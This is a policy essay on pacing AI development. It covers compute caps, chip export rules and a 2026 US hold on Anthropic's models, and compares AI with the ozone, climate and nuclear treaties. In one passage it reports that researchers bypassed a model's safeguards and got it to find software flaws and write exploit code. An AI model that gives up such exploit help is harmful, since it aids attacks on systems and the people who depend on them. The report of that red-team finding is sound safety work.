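A cap on compute can apply to single training runs or to a country's whole stock of chips. A limit on the size of a training run does not affect a hospital's use of diagnostic software. But developers train and run models on much the same hardware, so a limit on the total stock makes chips scarcer and each request to a model more expensive, and the buyers with the least money are the first to stop buying.

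The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group, expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless its development stops. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, required. Members would also track chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips.

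A cap this low would restrict countries that are behind in AI as well as the leaders. India could train only small versions of the national models its foreign minister defended at the UN. Sixteen H100s cost around half a million dollars, so even a university in Nairobi with a modest cluster might have to accept monitoring. People in poor countries would keep the AI they have, because the draft is meant to preserve existing applications. But their governments could not opt out. A single hidden data centre could defeat the arrangement, so the draft allows members to act against dangerous development in states that have not joined.

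### Would followers catch up?

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council in September 2026 that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He said that if a few set the pace while restrictions held others back, existing divides would worsen and a safety agenda could turn into technological exclusion (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). In the same speech, he welcomed the recognition that competition was driving a race nobody could win safely (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality*, 2026). Pakistan thus seems to accept much of the case for pacing but to object to who would control it. It also has ties to China, one of the rivals, as a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that China is setting up.

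Whether a pause amounts to gatekeeping depends on its rules. Suppose a leading country's models score 100 on some capability scale, a follower's score 80, and both normally improve by 20 points a year. The table shows what their scores would be after two years.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 140 | 120 | 20 |
| Nobody may go above 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Everybody stops training | 100 | 80 | 20 |
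| Everybody improves at half speed | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Chip controls halve the follower's speed only | 140 | 100 | 40 |

A ceiling lets the follower catch up after a year. If everyone stops, the follower stays 20 points behind. If everyone moves at half speed, the gap is still 20 points, but the follower needs two years instead of one to cover that distance. Dar's warning fits chip controls best, since they double the gap. Some American and British commentators have the opposite fear, that the follower will catch up. Leavy (2026), for example, called the plan "a gift to China".

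Amodei wants to preserve the ranking. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He has also long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. A ceiling would hurt the leading country less than the table suggests, because its companies would keep their customers, chips and researchers and could prepare for the ceiling to be raised.

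Pakistan differs from the follower in this example because it trains no frontier models, so a chance to catch up with the leaders would do it little good. It has more reason to care whether its companies can buy chips and use other countries' models, and a training pause need not affect either. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital rights lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that the brakes "sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them. Two American policies show how those governments can use the brakes.

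### Who may buy the chips

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. The United States and 18 allies could buy them more or less freely. More than 100 other countries, including India, Israel and Switzerland, were each limited to roughly 50,000 chips up to 2027, though buyers and governments that met security conditions could get more. Countries under an American arms embargo, including DR Congo and Somalia as well as China and Russia, could buy none.

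Under the US AI Diffusion Rule, Nvidia would have lost sales, and middle-tier countries with plans for large data centres would have lost the most. The cap of 50,000 chips would have constrained India and the United Arab Emirates. Most poor countries planned nothing on that scale, so the rule would have changed little in practice for Ghana or Bangladesh, although it put them in a lower tier than Belgium. DR Congo might have lost more than those two countries, because an embargo meant for weapons would also have kept out the chips for a modest public data centre.

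In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation" (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). Separate controls on China remained, but Trump loosened them. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip than it had been allowed to sell in China, to approved customers there if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case in January 2026.

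The United States now offers friendly countries partnerships instead of assigning them to tiers. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Israel belong to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for chip supply and advanced manufacturing, and India joined in February 2026, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). India and Israel have moved from the middle tier into the alliance in about a year. Countries with less to offer may find this system harder than the old one, because there is no published quota to plan around.

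### The hold on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a few trusted organisations working on cyber-defence. On 12 June the US Commerce Department applied export controls to the models themselves, barring foreign nationals from using either, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, a person close to the company said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

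The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is correct, the order took a good deal away from legitimate users and very little from attackers.

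Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. They could still use Anthropic's older models, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so most of them probably lost convenience more than anything they relied on. Network defenders had more at stake. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who studies security policy at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that American allies were supposed to be using such models for cyber-defence at exactly that time. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that the order even affected the US National Security Agency, which was using Mythos.

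Rich allies seemed less troubled by the interruption itself than by learning that it could happen. The British government asked for an exemption, and Washington refused. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said France would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight. "It is never a good idea to have one option," said Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, as quoted in Gillies and Ma (2026), *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*. A German member of the European Parliament proposed that the EU pool its compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK.

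If other countries build their own AI systems because they no longer trust American ones, they pay for the duplication and American companies lose customers. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign governments might conclude they should not build their future on American AI. Independence would be expensive for Europe, where European Commission plans published nine days before the order foresee about €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, AI and software over ten years. The Commission had not settled who would pay. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubted that Europe should try to match American AI and suggested smaller models and alliances instead.

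Poor countries can afford much less of this insurance. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that at the G7 summit that month, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, while Macron led talks about supplying them through "trusted partners". The two ideas differ in whom they would help. A list of trusted partners would probably include France and Canada, and would leave a hospital in Dhaka with the same problem.

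The hold ended in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to around 100 organisations in the United States, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and it promised US officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The new filter also blocks more coding requests that are harmless, so users everywhere bear a small part of the burden. Anthropic and US officials settled the terms between themselves, although the order had been aimed at foreigners. Meanwhile, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the US government (Newsday, 2026).

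### Open-weight models

Companies that sell closed models would gain from limits on open-weight ones because they would face less cheap competition. The losers would include open-weight developers like Moonshot, and users who cannot afford closed models or who fear another June 2026. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so a ban would affect only future releases. A ministry in Dhaka would keep the model it had already downloaded but fall further behind each year. If the rule delayed open releases by a year instead of banning them, the ministry would never be more than one extra year behind.

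The best reason to limit open-weight models is that anyone who downloads one can keep it. If a model turned out to be good at designing pathogens or breaking into banks, attackers could keep it too.

### The price of a year

The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could add about 4 percent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy in a decade, which allows a rough estimate of what a delay would cost. Suppose the gain comes in ten equal annual steps of 0.4 percent, and a pause postpones each step by a year. Output would then be 0.4 percent lower than without the pause in each of the ten years, and the delayed path would catch up in the eleventh. Ignoring growth and discounting, the total loss would be 10 × 0.4, or 4 percent of one year's output.

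Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would cost the region ten years' output, or 1,000 percent of one year's output. The delay then pays for itself if it cuts the probability of a catastrophe by more than 4/1,000, or 0.4 percentage points. Different assumptions change this threshold considerably.

| Gain from AI over ten years | Part of the gain postponed | Cost of a catastrophe | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
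|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | All | 10 years' output | 0.4 points |
| 4% | A quarter | 10 years' output | 0.1 points |
| 4% | All | 2 years' output | 2 points |
| 20% | All | 10 years' output | 2 points |

A pause that applied only to frontier training might well belong in the second row. Much of the region's gain depends on electricity, trained staff and firms that learn to use existing models. A bank in Lagos that plans to adopt a 2025 model in 2028 can still do so if developers in California stop training new ones. The region would still lose something, because new models may do the same work more cheaply or handle languages that today's models handle badly. But a finance minister who counted the whole 4 percent as lost under a frontier pause would probably overestimate the loss several times over.

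The calculation also assumes that AI's contribution stops growing after ten years. If AI kept adding 0.4 percent a year, a one-year delay would leave output 0.4 percent lower in every later year as well. Over 30 years the loss would be 12 percent of a year's output, and the delay would have to cut the risk by 1.2 percentage points to offset that loss.

### Who is more exposed?

Poor countries may have the most to gain from restraint because they are less able to cope with misuse and accidents. In 2016 thieves used fraudulent transfer orders to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, and in 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after criminals disabled government computer systems. Neither attack needed advanced AI. If AI makes such attacks easier, governments with few security specialists will have the most trouble stopping them. An engineered pandemic would probably also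 kill more people where hospitals are weak and vaccines arrive late. If a catastrophe would cost sub-Saharan Africa 20 years of output instead of ten, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by just 0.2 percentage points.

How far this supports restraint depends on the policy. A training pause leaves today's models, which criminals already use, in circulation. Restricted release keeps a powerful hacking tool from criminals, but may also keep it from the people defending Bangladesh's central bank. Countries with few computerised services offer hackers fewer targets, so the most exposed may be those that have put their banks and ministries online faster than they have trained people to protect them. The argument is more convincing for engineered pandemics and loss of control, because national borders would offer little protection from either.

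### The cost in lives

Economic output doesn't include longer life, which some people consider the main benefit AI could offer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, described how delay could harm people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Because everyone now alive will die without a radical advance in medicine, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If people have 40 years left on average and a safe superintelligence would give them 1,400, building it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

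That figure comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. Amodei proposes a delay of a year or two, which changes the calculation. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay would prevent more deaths among people now alive than it caused, provided that it cut the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom also models delays of different lengths and finds that, under many assumptions, the best course is to move quickly until the system is nearly ready and then pause briefly before full deployment.

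Bostrom's 2026 argument counts only people already alive. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he also counted future generations and concluded that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Someone who gives future people even a small fraction of that weight will accept a much longer pause than 0.75 points of risk would justify.

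Delay would harm some people now alive more than others. In a rich country, roughly 5 percent of 80-year-olds die within a year, compared with about 0.1 percent of 20-year-olds. Considering only their own survival, 80-year-olds should want a year's delay only if it cuts the risk from AI by 5 percentage points, while a cut of 0.1 points would be enough for 20-year-olds. About half of the people in sub-Saharan Africa are under 20, so by this reasoning people there have more reason to accept delay than people in Japan or Italy. The region also has high death rates from diseases such as malaria, which doctors already know how to prevent and treat. A superintelligence that discovered new cures would help those patients only if somebody also got the medicine to them.

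## What did scientific consensus settle in the ozone and climate negotiations?

Scientists eventually agreed firmly on both ozone depletion and climate change, but governments have had far more success with ozone. Governments have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which serves the members of the ozone treaty. On climate change, they spent November 2026 arguing about who should give up fossil fuels and who should pay.

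### A treaty before the proof

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. But for the next decade nobody measured an ozone loss that they could firmly attribute to CFCs. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cutting CFCs.

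Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay in Antarctica had fallen by about a third. Some researchers blamed CFCs, while others suspected solar activity or changing air currents. Diplomats therefore largely left the Antarctic hole out of their calculations and relied on models of a slow global decline. On 16 September 1987, two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised members to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s. Research aircraft were flying through the hole that month, and the measurements that tied it to chlorine came out about two weeks after the signing. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 14 March 1988, a day before a panel led by NASA announced that ozone was also thinning over the populated north.

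The United States had good reason to act on incomplete evidence. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports official estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them benefits of roughly $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, so signing made sense if there was more than a 0.6 percent chance that the theory of ozone depletion was right. The benefit estimate covers generations and depends on how officials valued a life, but it could be 100 times too high and still exceed the costs. The United States would also have gained by acting alone, with benefits of about $1.4 trillion, so it did not have to wait for other countries.

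### What China and India wanted

China and India at first stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol. It already allowed ten extra years for developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year, but the two governments also wanted money and technology. Rich countries had released most of the CFCs in the atmosphere, and countries just starting to equip homes with refrigerators would have to use unfamiliar and probably more expensive chemicals.

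When the treaty's members met in London in June 1990, delegates generally agreed that recent data left no doubt about the danger, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP)'s official record, *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The head of the World Meteorological Organization told them that a new assessment had traced the Antarctic losses to CFCs and had found ozone declining over the middle latitudes of both hemispheres. Mostafa Tolba, who ran UNEP, said that halving production would not save the ozone layer. The treaty's 60 members accounted for over 90 percent of the production and consumption of the chemicals, but China and India, which had more than a third of the world's people, were still outside it. They had bargaining power because the refrigerators they had yet to build could use the chemicals.

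The delegates argued about money and technology instead. Some wanted contributions to follow the UN's usual scale, and others wanted them based on each country's 1986 consumption of the chemicals. One delegate from a developing country complained that rich countries said they could not guarantee transfers of harmless technology, even though they could pass laws against exporting harmful technology. A large donor insisted that the programme set no precedent for other negotiations.

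The parties agreed that industrialised members would stop producing and consuming CFCs by 2000, apart from limited production for developing countries. They also agreed that a Multilateral Fund would pay developing countries' "incremental costs", the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory costs $10 million to build for CFCs and $12 million for a substitute, the incremental cost is $2 million. The fund's budget for its first three years was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. Britain offered at least $9 million, or $15 million if other major consumers joined.

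India's representative said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. She said she would recommend it to her government, and China's representative promised to do the same. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* counts 17 countries that joined in the year after the London meeting.

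This looks like state B's move from pact 1 to pact 2 in the earlier example. The parties agreed on the danger, and the reluctant countries signed once the division of costs changed. Trade rules also changed their incentives. The treaty required members to stop trading CFCs with non-members and eventually to stop importing their refrigerators and air conditioners. Because most of the market was inside the treaty, a Chinese manufacturer that hoped to export would have had few customers left if China had stayed out. The stronger evidence that scientists gathered between 1987 and 1990 probably also made rich countries more willing to pay. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the fund and the rules on technology transfer with much of the treaty's success, but doubts that negotiators can copy it elsewhere.

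The sums at stake in the ozone negotiations were small because CFCs had substitutes. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter. CFCs were a cheap commodity, so a ban that forced customers to buy newer, more expensive chemicals had some advantages for a company with the laboratories to develop them. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that, because of these substitutes, the benefits were large enough for rich countries to pay poor ones not to build ozone-depleting industries.

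The members still argue about money. In Kigali in November 2026, they set the fund's 2027–2029 budget at $695 million, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years. Their expert panel had put the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat nonetheless calls the package adequate. Much of the money now goes towards reducing hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate.

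### Surer science, the same quarrel

The IPCC, founded in 1988, became steadily more certain that people were warming the planet.

| IPCC report | Finding on human influence | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Clear detection unlikely for a decade or more | 1992: climate convention, with no binding cuts |
| 1995 | "Discernible" on the balance of evidence | 1997: Kyoto Protocol, with binding cuts for rich countries only |
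| 2001 | Likely the main cause of recent warming | 2001: the United States rejects Kyoto |
| 2007 | Very likely the main cause | 2009: Copenhagen Accord, with a 2°C limit and a promise of $100 billion a year |
| 2013 | Extremely likely the main cause | 2015: Paris Agreement, under which every country sets its own target |
| 2021 | Unequivocal | 2024: a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035 |

The 1992 climate convention contains the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which some campaigners now want to apply to AI. Governments could all sign it because it did not specify how much more rich countries had to do, or when a growing economy would have to join the group with heavier duties. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter around 2006, but the convention still classes it as a developing country.

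In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It said the United States should not sign any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting developing countries' emissions over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Byrd, who represented the coal state of West Virginia, accepted that people were probably warming the climate, while Hagel doubted the science. They could sponsor the same resolution because neither condition depended on whether the science was right.

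George W. Bush cited the vote when he rejected Kyoto in March 2001. He objected to the cost and to the exemption of China and India, and also mentioned that the science was incomplete. Three months later the US National Academy of Sciences broadly endorsed the IPCC's conclusions in a report the White House had requested. Bush acknowledged the report, stressed what scientists still did not know, and again called Kyoto "fatally flawed".

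Sunstein gives an estimate that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. More certainty that people were warming the planet could not have closed that gap, but a much higher estimate of the damage to the United States might have. Other economists put the damage from warming far higher.

At Copenhagen, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, but reached that sum two years late. The Paris Agreement avoided much of the fight over cuts by letting each country choose its own. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the latest climate talks, credits the years since Paris with a fall in expected warming from more than 4°C, on some projections, to about 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their current plans. Developed countries still had the duty to provide finance.

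In 2024, developing countries asked for $1.3 trillion a year in climate finance. Rich countries promised to take the lead in mobilising $300 billion a year by 2035, and the $1.3 trillion became a looser target for money from all sources. Thwaites (2026), in *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31*, puts rich countries' 2024 total at a record $136.7 billion. That amount would have to grow by about 7 percent a year to reach the $300 billion goal.

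Donors are promising less climate finance and governments have cut aid budgets, although they accept the same climate science as before. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, calculated that new pledges of public money come to $11.7 billion a year, compared with recent levels of around $40 billion. The United States has withdrawn from international climate efforts, and Britain is the only major donor with a new multi-year pledge. The total counts announcements rather than payments, so it will rise if Germany, France and Japan announce new pledges.

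The COP31 climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall political agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a proposed pact that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance. Many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on money, including the failure to decide on a $120 billion target for adapting to the effects of warming. On 13 November, the UN's secretary-general had warned that even tripling adaptation funds would meet less than a third of vulnerable countries' needs, according to Global Issues' *COP31* (2026).

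In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for the pact's collapse, saying it threatened to walk out over fossil fuels. They write for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and report that many of those countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. Some vulnerable countries sided with the EU, so the dispute was not simply between rich and poor. The draft repeated that 1.5°C of warming is much less dangerous than 2°C and that countries have differentiated responsibilities, but neither statement determined who had to stop burning oil.

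### Free-riders or domestic losers?

Most theorists blame free-riding for slow progress in climate negotiations, because every country benefits from other countries' emissions cuts whether or not it makes its own. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with officials and found little support for this explanation. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what others did, and whether or not a treaty dealt with free-riding. They think conflict between winners and losers within each country can explain the same record.

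Several well-known cases fit Aklin and Mildenberger's account. Finland, Norway and Sweden introduced carbon taxes in 1990 and 1991, before there was a climate treaty. The EU and Japan ratified Kyoto after Bush had rejected it. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014 after a change of government, although the scientific evidence had become stronger. The Byrd–Hagel vote is harder to interpret. Senators may have feared that China would free-ride on American cuts, or they may have been protecting coal mines and car factories and used China as a convenient argument. Aklin and Mildenberger acknowledge that the two theories often predict the same behaviour.

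In their reply, *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) argued that the evidence could not test the theory, because standard models of free-riding do not predict that countries copy each other or that they do nothing without a treaty.

In the earlier three-country model, a selfish country keeps cutting until another unit would cost it as much as it gains. This happens when its cut equals *b*, its benefit from each unit, whatever the others do. Countries with benefits of 1, 2 and 3 therefore cut 1, 2 and 3 units without a treaty. They are still free-riding, because these cuts add up to 6 units, while the best total for the group is 18.

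Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* that defenders of the free-riding theory still had no evidence for it. The complaint is fair, but it does not make the original tests sound.

Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022) devised a better test in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*. If free-riding were the main reason for weak policies, countries with more people should have higher carbon prices, because more of the damage they prevent is their own (in the model, their *b* is larger). The researchers compared carbon prices in 2020, controlling for other differences between countries, and found no support for this prediction.

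Other countries' behaviour may still affect what voters want. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten large emitters for *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*. Public support for ambitious policy rose when a foreign government pledged action unconditionally, but not when the pledge depended on others' efforts. This is discouraging for negotiators, because conditional offers are central to most treaty bargaining.

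The two explanations can also work together. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, argues that the costs of action fall heavily on fossil fuel producers, who lobby against it or pass the costs on to consumers, and that collective action fails as a result. Payments between governments would not fix this unless the money reached those blocking the policy. The ozone fund had an advantage because it could pay for changes in the factories that had to switch chemicals.

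Sabel and Victor argue that governments can start solving practical problems before they settle distributional fights. The ozone negotiations give this view some support. Industry engineers on the treaty's technical committees found substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals in one use after another, and each substitute reduced the costs in dispute.

### When evidence changed minds

Peter Haas's work on expert communities suggests that science can change what a government or a company wants. Both negotiations contain examples. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman wrote to US senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts in CFCs. The NASA-led panel announced its findings on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont said it would phase out production. DuPont was also working on substitutes, which must have made the findings easier to accept. Britain had resisted deep cuts in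 1987, but in London in 1990 Margaret Thatcher told delegates that the existing targets were not ambitious enough.

Some climate positions also shifted after assessments. In 1997, less than two years after IPCC scientists had found a discernible human influence on the climate, BP's chief executive, John Browne, publicly accepted that the risk justified action. In 2019 Britain adopted a legal target of net-zero emissions, following advice that drew on the IPCC's 2018 report on the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming.

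Companies and governments that expected to lose from climate policy worked hard to dispute the science. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby of oil, coal and car companies, publicly questioned it through the 1990s, although its own technical advisers had written in 1995 that the basic science "cannot be denied". At the 2018 climate talks, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C. *Doomsday Déjà vu*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, disputed the success of the Montreal Protocol to argue against Kyoto.

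In these cases, opponents cast doubt on the science as a tactic in a distributional dispute, which they would hardly have done if evidence made no difference. Firmer science made the tactic harder to use, but opponents could then object on grounds of cost and fairness, as Bush did in 2001.

### Which of ozone's advantages does AI have?

| What helped with ozone | Ozone around 1990 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
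| Few producers | A few chemical companies | A few frontier developers and chip suppliers |
| Cheap substitutes | New chemicals for most uses | Existing models for many uses, but nothing that replaces a lead over rivals |
| Small, predictable sums | $240 million over three years | Anywhere from modest to enormous, depending on who needs compensation |
| Pressure on outsiders | A ban on trade with non-members | Control of advanced chips, but not of models already downloaded |
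| Gains from acting alone | Very large for the United States | Doubtful if a rival carries on |

AI most resembles ozone in having few major producers. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia dominate their markets more than DuPont ever dominated CFCs. A coalition that included the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan could deny advanced chips to countries that refused to join, much as the ozone treaty's members could refuse to trade with non-members. But withholding chips would not stop a ministry or a criminal gang from using a model it had already downloaded, whereas a refrigerator factory needs new coolant every year.

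The lack of substitutes is a problem mainly for the countries and companies that lead in AI. If a treaty stopped the training of stronger models, a hospital in Dhaka could keep using the ones it has, and somebody could pay for the chips to run them. The United States and China would be giving up their lead, which has no substitute. DuPont could expect to sell another chemical after the ban on CFCs, but a frontier AI company whose investors have paid for future models would have weaker prospects unless its rivals stopped as well.

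Delegates in London adopted a preamble stating that "the magnitude of funds necessary is predictable". Engineers could count the factories and price the new equipment. Nobody can make a similar estimate for AI, because forecasts of its gains differ so widely. The first ozone budget was worth about $600 million at today's prices, less than a tenth of what the hardware of the leading AI system cost in 2025. A sum like that might pay for useful access to AI in some poor countries, but no government would give up a lead in AI for it.

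AI may be closer to ozone than to climate in who bears the risk. The likely victims of climate change are relatively poor and cannot pay wealthy emitters to stop, according to Legal Planet. Ozone depletion threatened people in rich countries with skin cancer, so governments with money had a reason to spend it. A loss of control over AI would also threaten rich countries, and if they believed in the danger, they could pay poorer countries to join them in restraining AI.

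## What happened when treaties traded restraint or cooperation for access?

The ozone fund offered developing countries money. Negotiators on nuclear weapons and pandemics instead offered access to civilian nuclear technology for states that give up nuclear weapons, and to vaccines for states that share dangerous viruses. Governments hardly disputed the danger in either case. The nuclear bargain has lasted more than half a century, though governments often complain about its terms. The pandemic bargain is unfinished because governments adopted an agreement in May 2025 before settling what countries would get for sharing their viruses.

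### An offer the Soviet Union refused

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, which passed unanimously in January 1946, created a commission to work towards eliminating atomic weapons and spreading the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Only the United States had the bomb. That June its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of the industry, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no great power could use its veto to protect a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

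The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with all bombs banned and destroyed before controls began. It would have had to stop its own bomb project under Baruch's order while the Americans still had a stockpile, whereas the Soviet order required the Americans to give up their monopoly before inspectors could tell whether anyone was secretly building bombs. The commission backed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent and went no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

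This dispute was partly distributional, since either order would have favoured one side for years. But it is hard to think of a side payment that would have settled it. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the country, so rivalry and disputes over verification would probably have defeated any version of the plan.

### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

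The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, required less of the great powers. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting material from civilian plants.

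In return, Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to help others develop it if they can. Members also promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The treaty entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*.

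Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, an inspector can find out whether Sweden is diverting plutonium more easily than anyone can say when the United States would be breaching its duty to negotiate in good faith. Article IV also does not specify how much help each country should get.

India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its diplomats had argued since the mid-1960s that a fair treaty would also limit existing nuclear arsenals, and that this one divided the world into two classes. The treaty recognized only states that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers, so China, which first tested one in 1964, qualified and India never could. India had also lost a border war to China in 1962, so fairness was probably not its only reason for keeping the option of building a bomb.

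In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978. Since 1992 its members have generally sold reactors and fuel to countries outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states only if the buyer opens all its nuclear facilities to inspection. They are especially reluctant to sell equipment for enriching uranium, because the same equipment can produce fuel for power stations and material for bombs. Many developing countries objected that a club of exporters had narrowed a right they had received in exchange for giving up weapons.

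Then in 2008, at American urging, the suppliers exempted India from the 1992 rule. India could now buy foreign reactors and uranium while keeping its bombs and staying outside the NPT. The IAEA gives technical help to its own member states whether or not they have joined the NPT, so Pakistan, another nuclear-armed non-member of the treaty, receives this help without having to sign, much like state B when its data centre came without conditions.

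### Did access buy restraint?

In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined the NPT in 1991. The treaty probably helped, but the access it offered to civilian technology may have contributed very little. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard in the 1970s to give up weapons programmes. Many smaller countries had no realistic prospect of getting a bomb and gained from knowing that their neighbours would not build one.

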